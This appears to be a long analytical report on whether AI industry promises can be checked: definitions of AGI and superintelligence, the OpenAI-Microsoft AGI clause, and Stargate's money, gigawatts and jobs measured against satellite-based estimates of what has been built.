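The US government has its own version of the leadership goal. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) states the aim of ensuring that the country "remains the global leader in AI innovation". The word "remains" implies that the United States already leads, so the government could fail only by losing that position. But one country could have the most compute and the best models while another had more factories using AI or more widely used free models. Nobody has said which of these would count as losing the lead, and the goal has no final date because the country is supposed to lead indefinitely.

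A date alone does little to make a goal verifiable. According to The Decoder, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have said they want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. This is more specific than anything in the table about AGI. But they also said they would "define what that means" when the time comes, and that they preferred this to trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. If OpenAI chooses the threshold on the due date, it can choose one it has already passed.

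### Attempts to measure AGI

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI sounds like a threshold, because "most" could mean more than half, but it is unclear whether that would be half of all tasks, working hours or wages. Fletcher and Khan point out that the humans in the comparison are also unspecified. They could be the best people at each task, a random person or an average. OpenAI's wording has also varied. In a February 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of economic value.

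Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test that comes closer to settling these questions, which Fletcher and Khan summarize as the "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent does a job for a trial period without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer then decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. If ten surgeons earn as much as a hundred cleaners, replacing either group would count equally. The test has a result and a threshold, but running it would take thousands of secret job trials, and many jobs require a body.

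*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale. It grades systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task they can do). The scale has five levels above "no AI".

| Level | Performance on the tasks in question |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
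| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

A system can rate high on one task and low in general ability. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its narrow task, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging in general ability. Their percentiles set definite thresholds, and the scale excludes physical tasks, which removes one source of argument. But they did not supply a test, which, as Fletcher and Khan note, leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them fairly.

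OpenAI followed with its own five-level scale in 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and systems that can do the work of a whole organization. Fortune (2024) observed that DeepMind's list does not include doing an organization's work. The two leading laboratories were therefore measuring progress toward AGI on scales that could not be converted into each other.

Dan Hendrycks and more than two dozen co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, went further in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organize human mental abilities and to design intelligence tests. They chose ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each:

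- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A system that scored 100% would be AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, where GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 10. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they did not keep what they learned from one conversation to the next. GPT-5 is now an old model, and current systems would presumably score higher.

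This definition comes much closer than the companies' definitions to something an outsider could check. Its weak point is that it weights ten abilities equally by convention, and different weights would give a different score. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, which sounds nearly finished, although Hendrycks and co-authors compare such a system to a person with amnesia. Another objection comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher whose 2019 account of intelligence Fletcher and Khan discuss. Chollet argued that developers can achieve high performance on a task with enough training data, so a better sign of intelligence is how efficiently a system learns skills it has not practiced. On this view, an exam stops being informative once developers start training for it. An independent examiner with unpublished questions would reduce the problem,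 but Hendrycks and co-authors did not create one.

Whether a model counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Elon Musk claimed in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 and its variants had already achieved a form of AGI, while Hendrycks and co-authors gave GPT-4 only about a quarter of the marks. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's ability to code at the level of the company's top engineers. Each of them may be right under their own definition. A promise about AGI is therefore verifiable only if the company chooses a definition in advance and lets someone else apply it.

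### Why superintelligence is harder

An AGI test can compare a system with people, because it only has to establish that the system does as well as they do. Superintelligence would exceed the human level that such a test measures. Hendrycks and co-authors' scale stops at a well-educated adult, so a system slightly better than that adult and one far better would both score 100%. Morris and colleagues include a top level for systems that outperform everyone, and they equate a general system at that level with superintelligence. But they provide no test for that level and no way to rank the systems that would reach it.

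People who use the word "superintelligence" disagree about how intelligent such a system would be. OpenAI has talked of a system more intelligent than all humans put together, according to Fortune, which asked where this belonged on the company's five levels and got no answer. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Guy Zidkia, the founder of a small AI company, who meant something more modest, intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field". Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". No one can check that number, because intelligence has no unit to multiply by a thousand. An IQ score, for example, mostly reflects how a person ranks among other people, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent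 as one with an IQ of 70.

Grading is also difficult for some tasks. A mathematician can check a proof that no mathematician could have found, and a programmer can run code to see if it works. A system's advice on foreign policy is harder to grade if it is supposed to be better than any expert's, because the examiners might have to wait years for the outcome and could not observe what would have happened under the experts' plan.

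A company could still set a verifiable goal. For instance, it could promise that by December 31, 2030, one of its systems will beat the best human teams in at least 38 of 40 named fields, on new problems that an outside body sets and grades. It could choose only fields in which graders can recognize a good answer, and put money in escrow that it forfeits if it fails. This goal would be narrower than "superintelligence for everyone", because it wouldn't cover who gets to use the system, but an outsider could check whether the company had met it.

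### The government's "Super Intelligence"

The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired another meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order telling executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A few days earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that this was already a technical term.

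The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever falls under "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and film recommendation software both fit that definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at November 28. Giella's account of December 6 mentions only the existing definition. The lawyer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, said that for companies that manage compliance with AI rules, the order creates a problem of terminology but leaves the law's definitions unchanged for now.

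Officials use the term "super intelligence" inconsistently. Giella found that when the Department of Energy announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a leading language model that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

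The order makes the term easier to verify in one respect, because lawyers can apply the federal definition. But the definition sets the threshold so low that every builder passed it years ago. Even a data center that runs a film recommender counts as a Super Intelligence data center. A company that promises officials "Super Intelligence" could therefore later argue that it had delivered. The government's term also sounds the same as the industry's "superintelligence", since they differ only in spacing and capital letters. Anyone who wants to hold a company to the older meaning now has to specify it in writing.

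### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had contracts with important terms that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. They are the fullest real test of whether a contract can rely on that word. The contracts are not public, so their history comes from the companies' announcements and from reporters who learned of internal documents.

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the clause's public wording over the years. In July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's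 commercial rights to its technology would end. This gave OpenAI's mission a consequence that the charter alone did not, since an investor had agreed to lose its rights when they might be worth the most.

Under the clause, according to TechRadar, OpenAI could declare AGI by itself until October 2025. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the contract depended on an event that neither company could prove, so it gave one of them the right to decide. Such a right has value even if its holder never uses it, because the other side must allow for that possibility whenever they renegotiate.

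The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents OpenAI had given investors put that total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the standard in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to produce the profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

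Accountants can measure profits, so this resembles the restaurant owner's switch from excellent food to 20,000 meals, and it has a similar flaw. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with an AI that nobody would call general. An AGI that OpenAI gave away might earn nothing and so fail the test, unless "able to generate" includes profits that OpenAI could have made but chose not to. A judge would then have to estimate what the system could earn, which brings back some of the vagueness. Fletcher and Khan also ask whether the AI itself must create the economic value, or whether any profit attributed to the product would count.

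The reported threshold did protect Microsoft well, because OpenAI could not invoke AGI until it had a system capable of generating enough money to pay the early investors everything they were owed. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, who imagined OpenAI handing its investors a check for their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to work for humanity.

In October 2025 the companies added a judge. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a for-profit company, and the new agreement that came with it, which OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, provided for an "independent expert panel" to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. If it agreed with OpenAI, several things would follow:

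- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service would end.

Microsoft would keep its rights to the models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The original clause was meant to cut off those rights, so reaching AGI would now have much smaller consequences. The revenue share alone still gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the panel to reject the claim. At the 20% rate that a source later gave CNBC, OpenAI owed Microsoft $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue.

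A panel makes sense when the parties cannot prove a fact in court, because the court then only has to establish what the panel decided. But the panel needs criteria to apply. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use, or what AGI meant. The contract may have contained a good definition that outsiders never saw. In a joint statement on February 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" and said that the definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. OpenAI had announced new funding and partners that day, including Amazon, and the statement was meant to reassure people that the new deals did not alter the agreement with Microsoft.

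Two months later, on April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without the clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stay at the same percentage until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but their total is now capped. Microsoft's license to the models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, agreed, adding that OpenAI might now never have to announce that it had reached AGI.

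| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | A definition that the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The revenue share, research rights and Azure's exclusivity |
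| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing; payments stop after 2030 or at a cap |

### Why the companies dropped the clause

One explanation is that nobody could verify whether AGI had been reached, and both companies got tired of having so much money depend on it. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had dismissed the idea of a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself. The 2023 profit figure and the 2025 panel also fit this explanation, since both look like attempts to fix a condition that nobody could apply.

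The companies replaced the AGI clause with a calendar date and a cap on payments, both easy to verify. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue, if all of its revenue counts, and an auditor could confirm when that happened. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it is owed. The companies had also been willing to use technical conditions they could measure. For example, the October 2025 agreement limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

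The timing is harder to explain this way. AGI was as vague in 2019 as in 2026, and the companies accepted that for almost seven years. They had created the panel only six months earlier, and there is no report that it ever met, let alone failed to reach a verdict. In late 2024, they were also reportedly considering removing the clause, while AGI still had its reported dollar threshold, the most measurable test it ever had. This suggests that one or both companies disliked the clause's effects, not only its vagueness.

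OpenAI and Microsoft had several commercial reasons to renegotiate in the spring of 2026. In February, Amazon had agreed to distribute a new OpenAI platform for AI agents and said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute that deal but did not sue. According to *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft*, the April amendment ended the threat, and a day later OpenAI announced that Amazon's cloud would distribute its models. OpenAI was also seeking business customers, many of whom use Amazon or Google, and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Future shareholders would presumably want to know how much the company owes Microsoft without having to predict when AGI will arrive.

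Microsoft had its own reasons for the change. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, which worried some investors. David Berry, an analyst at the firm where Foley works, thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and turning partly to Anthropic. His colleague Wes Miller thought the change would help with regulators concerned that Microsoft was locking customers in.

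Accounts of the bargain differ on who gave up what. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a revenue share. *An amicable split* instead lists the removal of a clause among the things Microsoft got in return. The deal had many parts, so both accounts can be true. The companies said only that they wanted simplicity, flexibility, certainty and "greater predictability", which fits either account.

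The commercial reasons explain why the clause ended when it did better than the vagueness of "AGI" does. They might have been enough to end it even if AGI had been as easy to recognize as a Moon landing. A clear test that OpenAI was about to pass would have threatened Microsoft's income more than a vague one, giving Microsoft a stronger reason to buy its way out. The vagueness better explains why the companies settled on a date and a dollar cap instead of a more precise definition. It also made the clause easier to give up, since neither side could be sure what it was worth. If the companies published the definition from their 2025 contract, outsiders could judge how much of the trouble came from the vagueness of the term.

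OpenAI and Microsoft removed the best-known penalty that either would have faced over AGI. OpenAI still describes its mission in terms of AGI, but its payments to Microsoft will be the same whether it builds AGI in 2027 or never does.

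## Promised money, power and jobs against what has been built

OpenAI can claim for years that it is building AGI without being proved wrong, but outsiders can count the dollars, gigawatts and jobs that Stargate's partners promised. Nearly halfway through the four-year plan, the first campus is running at or near full size. Most of the other American campuses on the original list are still under construction, and projects that OpenAI announced in Britain, Norway and Argentina have stalled or gone to another company.

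### The $100 billion and the $500 billion

In the launch statement, OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that Stargate would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately", with SoftBank responsible for the financing. Elon Musk replied online that they didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman rejected this, according to IntuitionLabs' *Stargate Project* (2025), a consultancy's running history of the venture. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion, and that the rest would come from Oracle, MGX, other investors and loans.

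On August 7, 2025, more than six months after the launch, Bloomberg reported that the venture had not started and had raised none of the money for its $500 billion budget. It attributed the delay to uncertain markets, trade policy and questions about the value of AI hardware. Construction in Abilene continued throughout that period. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing there to May 2024, almost eight months before the White House announcement. In May 2025, a joint venture of Crusoe and two financial firms secured $11.6 billion for the second phase, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Both accounts can be right, because the developer and its backers were paying for the buildings and didn't need a central Stargate fund. Abilene, the only campus the partners could show visitors in 2025, would probably have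 been built without the announcement.

The promise about the $100 billion is hard to break because a single payment in January would have been enough to "begin". Epoch AI estimates that the finished part of Abilene was worth about $3.9 billion in late September 2025 and $31.2 billion, or about 6% of $500 billion, in November 2026. The second figure leaves out money already spent on unfinished buildings and equipment orders, so total spending must be higher, possibly much higher.

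How close Stargate is to $500 billion also depends on what is counted. IntuitionLabs puts the price of the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, at $7 billion. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, a campus of that size would cost about $42 billion with its chips. In September 2025, OpenAI described its agreement with Oracle as worth more than $300 billion over five years, a period that runs past the end of Stargate's four. If that sum is what OpenAI will pay Oracle for computing, adding it to what Oracle spends on chips would count much of the same money twice.

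### Gigawatts planned, secured and running

In September 2025 OpenAI said that five new sites had brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Bisnow noted that the 7 GW included capacity from an $11.9 billion contract OpenAI had signed with CoreWeave in March. OpenAI also said it was on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. It seems to have missed that target, since IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI still put the total at well over 8 GW in February 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. It called this "ahead of schedule", which is true of the 2029 deadline given in the same announcement but not of the end-of-2025 target it had set in September.

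The April announcement also contains a stricter test than signed contracts. OpenAI wrote that financing and partnerships may change, but that "what matters is capacity coming online at scale, on time".

By that test, Abilene is a real achievement, if a few months late. The campus has eight buildings with about 103 MW of IT power each. Epoch AI estimates that the first was fully running in September 2025, the second in December, and the next two around May 2026. On September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight, or 618 MW. Epoch AI counts the last two as running since November 1, for a total of 824 MW, but it extrapolated that date from how long an earlier building took, and Oracle has not given one. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at the site.

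Epoch AI's total for Abilene is 824 MW of IT power, which corresponds to about 1.2 GW for the whole facility. That is 8% of Stargate's 10 GW target if the target refers to IT power and 12% if it refers to total power. OpenAI has not always made clear which it means. The table combines Epoch AI's April 2026 review of all seven American sites with later evidence.

| Site | Planned total power | Projected completion | Latest evidence |
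|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2026 | All eight buildings running, by estimate, in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 | Construction well underway in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | No finished roofs in June 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | No power online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations in February 2026 |
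| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some cleared land in February 2026 |

Five of these sites, with 8.1 GW between them, are projected to be finished in the last quarter of 2028. The four years end in January 2029, so a three-month delay would make most of Stargate late. Contracts from the summer of 2026 would add 3.2 GW in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*) and about 10 GW in Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

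The two SoftBank sites are the furthest behind what OpenAI announced. In September 2025, OpenAI said that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. In April 2026, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data center construction at Lordstown. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers, and the village has since banned future data centers. According to Epoch AI, Milam County still had no power online in July 2026.

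Electricity explains some of the delay. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe avoided a seven-year wait by buying turbines originally designed for passenger airplanes, but those turbines then became scarce too. In Shackelford County, the first gas plant permit covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas did not approve a larger one, for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, until November 19, 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies have been looking for sites of just 20 to 30 MW to meet immediate demand while the giant projects lag.

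### Projects that OpenAI gave up or paused

The September 2025 plans included a possible 600 MW expansion near the Abilene campus. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped it after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered leasing the site. Three weeks later, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take over the project, which OpenAI had declined to pursue, according to O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's part at 900 MW and says OpenAI decided to put its capacity elsewhere.

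OpenAI paused Stargate UK on April 9, 2026. It had planned to start with up to 8,000 chips there in early 2026 and perhaps reach 31,000 later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. The article also links the pause to the company's efforts to control spending before selling shares to the public. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* says the project depended on a memorandum of understanding with the government, which normally records intentions and does not oblige anyone to build.

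Stargate Norway was planned as a 230 MW campus in Narvik with 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. In April the developer, Nscale, announced that Microsoft would take the capacity, and the trade publication Network World reported that OpenAI had pulled out of talks, according to IntuitionLabs. In Argentina, OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for up to 500 MW and $25 billion, but by May 2026 nobody had presented the project to the Argentine government.

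The Norwegian and Texan cases differ from the other two because the data centers are still going ahead with another customer, so anyone counting only buildings would miss OpenAI's withdrawal. More changes may follow in the United States, where OpenAI was discussing lower expectations for its 2027 capacity after the November elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

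### How outsiders check a campus

Most of these capacity figures come from Epoch AI, which explains its calculations in its *Methodology*. The Doña Ana County campus, also known as Project Jupiter, is a useful example because so little of it exists yet.

Epoch AI finds a site through announcements, news reports or permits, then collects satellite images of it over time. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new roofs, and sharper commercial images show equipment. Cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. At Project Jupiter, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* records land clearing from October 2025 and foundations for two main buildings in February 2026. Images from June show structural work but no completed roofs and no sign of cooling, so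 Epoch AI lists the current capacity as zero.

Permits provide evidence about the parts of a project that haven't been built yet. Companies generally need an air quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings. For Project Jupiter, a stormwater permit lists the end of 2027 as the completion date for the work it covers. Epoch AI added a year to be cautious, giving a date of December 31, 2028.

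The next step is to estimate power from cooling, since the equipment has to be large enough to remove the heat from the chips. Epoch AI counts the units and fans, estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies, or 1.4 for most others, gives the power of the whole facility. Project Jupiter has no cooling units to count, so its projected 1,750 MW has to come from plans. The campus is supposed to have up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Dividing that by 1.4 gives exactly 1,750 MW, which is presumably how Epoch AI got its number.

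Finally, Epoch AI converts power into computing capacity. It works out which chips the site probably has, how many of them the power can support, and how many 8-bit operations they could perform per second at their theoretical peak. It then divides by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used older chip, to get "H100-equivalents". For Project Jupiter:

1.01 × 10²² / 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.1 million H100-equivalents

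Abilene has about 1.02 million. Project Jupiter would have five times Abilene's computing capacity with little more than twice the power, because Epoch AI assumes that chips installed in 2028 will do far more computing per watt. The estimate depends on that assumption as much as on satellite images.

Epoch AI also estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by about $38 billion per gigawatt. The $31.2 billion figure for Abilene is therefore an estimate of what a campus with that much IT power usually costs. It can't be used to tell whether Stargate's partners overspent, or who paid.

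Epoch AI's power estimates have wide margins. According to manufacturers' specifications, real cooling capacity could be half or double what its model predicts. In practice, its predictions were 77% to 118% of the other figures it could compare them with. It believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building after mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another.

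Estimates can also be wrong about when buildings start running. Epoch AI's April 2026 review counted four Abilene buildings as running, for 0.6 GW, because they looked complete from above. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings, and Epoch AI now says the third and fourth started running in late May. An outsider can easily repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic, but reading the images takes more skill, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to do it.

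The same method can be used to compare builders. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site Musk's company built is running about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, around 45% more than Abilene. If it uses about as much power per H100-equivalent as Abilene, it has some 1.2 GW of IT power, more than the 1 GW that xAI projected. Its present size doesn't show whether xAI reached 1 GW in the promised 12 months. Musk's company owns the chips and made a promise about one site, while Stargate depends on several developers, two chip owners and a tenant, any of whom can delay a campus.

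### Counting the jobs

The launch statement promised "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, and President Trump promised over 100,000 "almost immediately" in remarks quoted by Just Security. Neither explained what would count as a job.

Later announcements were a little clearer about jobs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle said that 4.5 GW of new capacity would create over 100,000 jobs, a figure that includes construction, operations and indirect work such as manufacturing and local services, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. In September OpenAI said it expected sites with over 5.5 GW of capacity to create 25,000 onsite jobs, plus tens of thousands elsewhere. So most of the 100,000 would be away from the data centers. Economists usually estimate indirect jobs with a model that multiplies spending by a ratio. Nobody can count these jobs by visiting a site, so this part of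 the promise is much harder to check than the rest.

Stargate's Abilene site had more than 6,400 construction workers in September 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. That is a lot for a city of about 130,000 people, but only about 6% of the jobs Trump had promised "almost immediately" eight months before. If the rest of Stargate needed as many workers per gigawatt, building all 10 GW at once would employ about 53,000 people. These jobs are also temporary, and an electrician who finishes in Abilene and moves to the campus in the next county might appear in the totals for both sites.

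Permanent jobs are far fewer. IntuitionLabs cites a Bloomberg figure of about 57 permanent jobs at Abilene, but doesn't make clear whether it covers the whole campus or only the first phase of two buildings. At that rate, 10 GW would employ roughly 500 people in the first case or 1,900 in the second. Stargate could create "hundreds of thousands" of jobs only if the count includes temporary work and a great deal of indirect employment, or if AI itself creates jobs in other industries.

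### Why promoters promise too much

This record is consistent with the Danish scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's research on very large projects. His *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2014) reported that nine out of ten megaprojects cost more than planned. Rail projects went over budget by an average of 45% and carried about half the expected passengers. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner reported that of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits.

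Flyvbjerg gives two main explanations. One is optimism, where planners expect their own project to go well and ignore how similar projects turned out. The other is strategic misrepresentation, where promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to get approval. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that actual costs were on average 28% above the estimates, and that the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes could not explain this, because honest forecasters would have been too high about as often as too low, and would have learned from experience. Even without dishonesty, whoever chooses among proposals will tend to pick those that look cheapest and most useful on paper, which are often the ones with the worst forecasts.

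AI data centers fit this account only partly. Railway promoters have a reason to announce a low cost, because taxpayers will object to a high one. Stargate's partners announced the highest number they could defend, because $500 billion impressed officials, suppliers and investors. Cost overruns would even help them keep the promise. If every campus cost 50% more than planned, they would reach $500 billion with a third fewer gigawatts. Flyvbjerg's work on schedules and benefits is more relevant, because the forecasts for Lordstown and for jobs look like the ones he studied.

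His research also found that projects that repeat a standard unit do much better than one-off designs. Solar farms went over budget by an average of 1%, compared with 120% for nuclear power plants. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the first took about 16 months from cleared land to operation. The power plants and substations are less standardized and seem to be causing more of the problems.

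Flyvbjerg's critics reply that plans often change for good reasons. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful, because people start projects they would otherwise avoid and then solve the problems. Flyvbjerg tested this on 2,062 projects in 2016 and found that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only about 22% of them. The engineering scholars Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui raised a different objection in 2018 that is harder to answer. They argued that many overruns come from changes in what a project includes, so the first estimate and the final bill are for different projects.

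This objection has some force for Stargate. Chips improve quickly, so a company that stuck to a 2025 site plan in 2028 would waste money. Dropping the Abilene expansion did little harm to the overall target if OpenAI got the same capacity elsewhere, and its total contracts kept growing. The objection is weaker for Stargate UK, which was meant to run AI for British public services and other sensitive users on computers in Britain. More capacity in Texas does not serve that purpose. OpenAI may have had a good reason to pause, since electricity is expensive in Britain, but it has not fulfilled that promise or replaced it.

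### What a working campus leaves open

If Stargate finishes every site on time, its partners will have kept a promise about inputs, but the chips could still be used for almost anything. Epoch AI acknowledges that it often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it each user has. It also can't infer the workload from the number of chillers, because a campus that serves advertisements would need the same cooling as one that trains a model for cancer research.

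Colossus 2 shows that a data center built for one company's mission can also serve other companies. xAI built it to pursue its goal of understanding the universe, but Epoch AI now lists its users as Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the AI startup Reflection, as well as Musk's own company.

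## What financing, investor disclosures and the use of compute show about purpose

Contracts and prospectuses show who has to be repaid for Colossus 2 and when, which satellite images can't. American companies must file a prospectus before they sell shares to the public, and SpaceX and Anthropic both filed one in 2026. Financing terms are only indirect evidence of motive, but they show what each investor expects to be paid for and how long a company could put its mission ahead of its revenue before it ran out of money.

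### What lenders and shareholders can wait for

Suppose a company needs $10 billion for a campus whose only purpose is to build AGI. The project has a 10% chance of succeeding and being worth $300 billion, and otherwise the money is lost. Shareholders who put up the $10 billion can expect $30 billion back on average, so some might take the gamble. A bank that lent the same sum for a year at 7% would receive $10.7 billion if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of about $1.1 billion. The bank would have to charge 900% interest to break even.

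Banks and bondholders lend against rent and other predictable income. They want a tenant whose ordinary business can pay the rent from a fixed date, and they usually want the income to exceed the loan payments by some margin. This limits what a company can do for its mission. If its managers decide that the next model needs another year of safety work, shareholders might accept the delay, but the company still has to pay its interest and rent on time.

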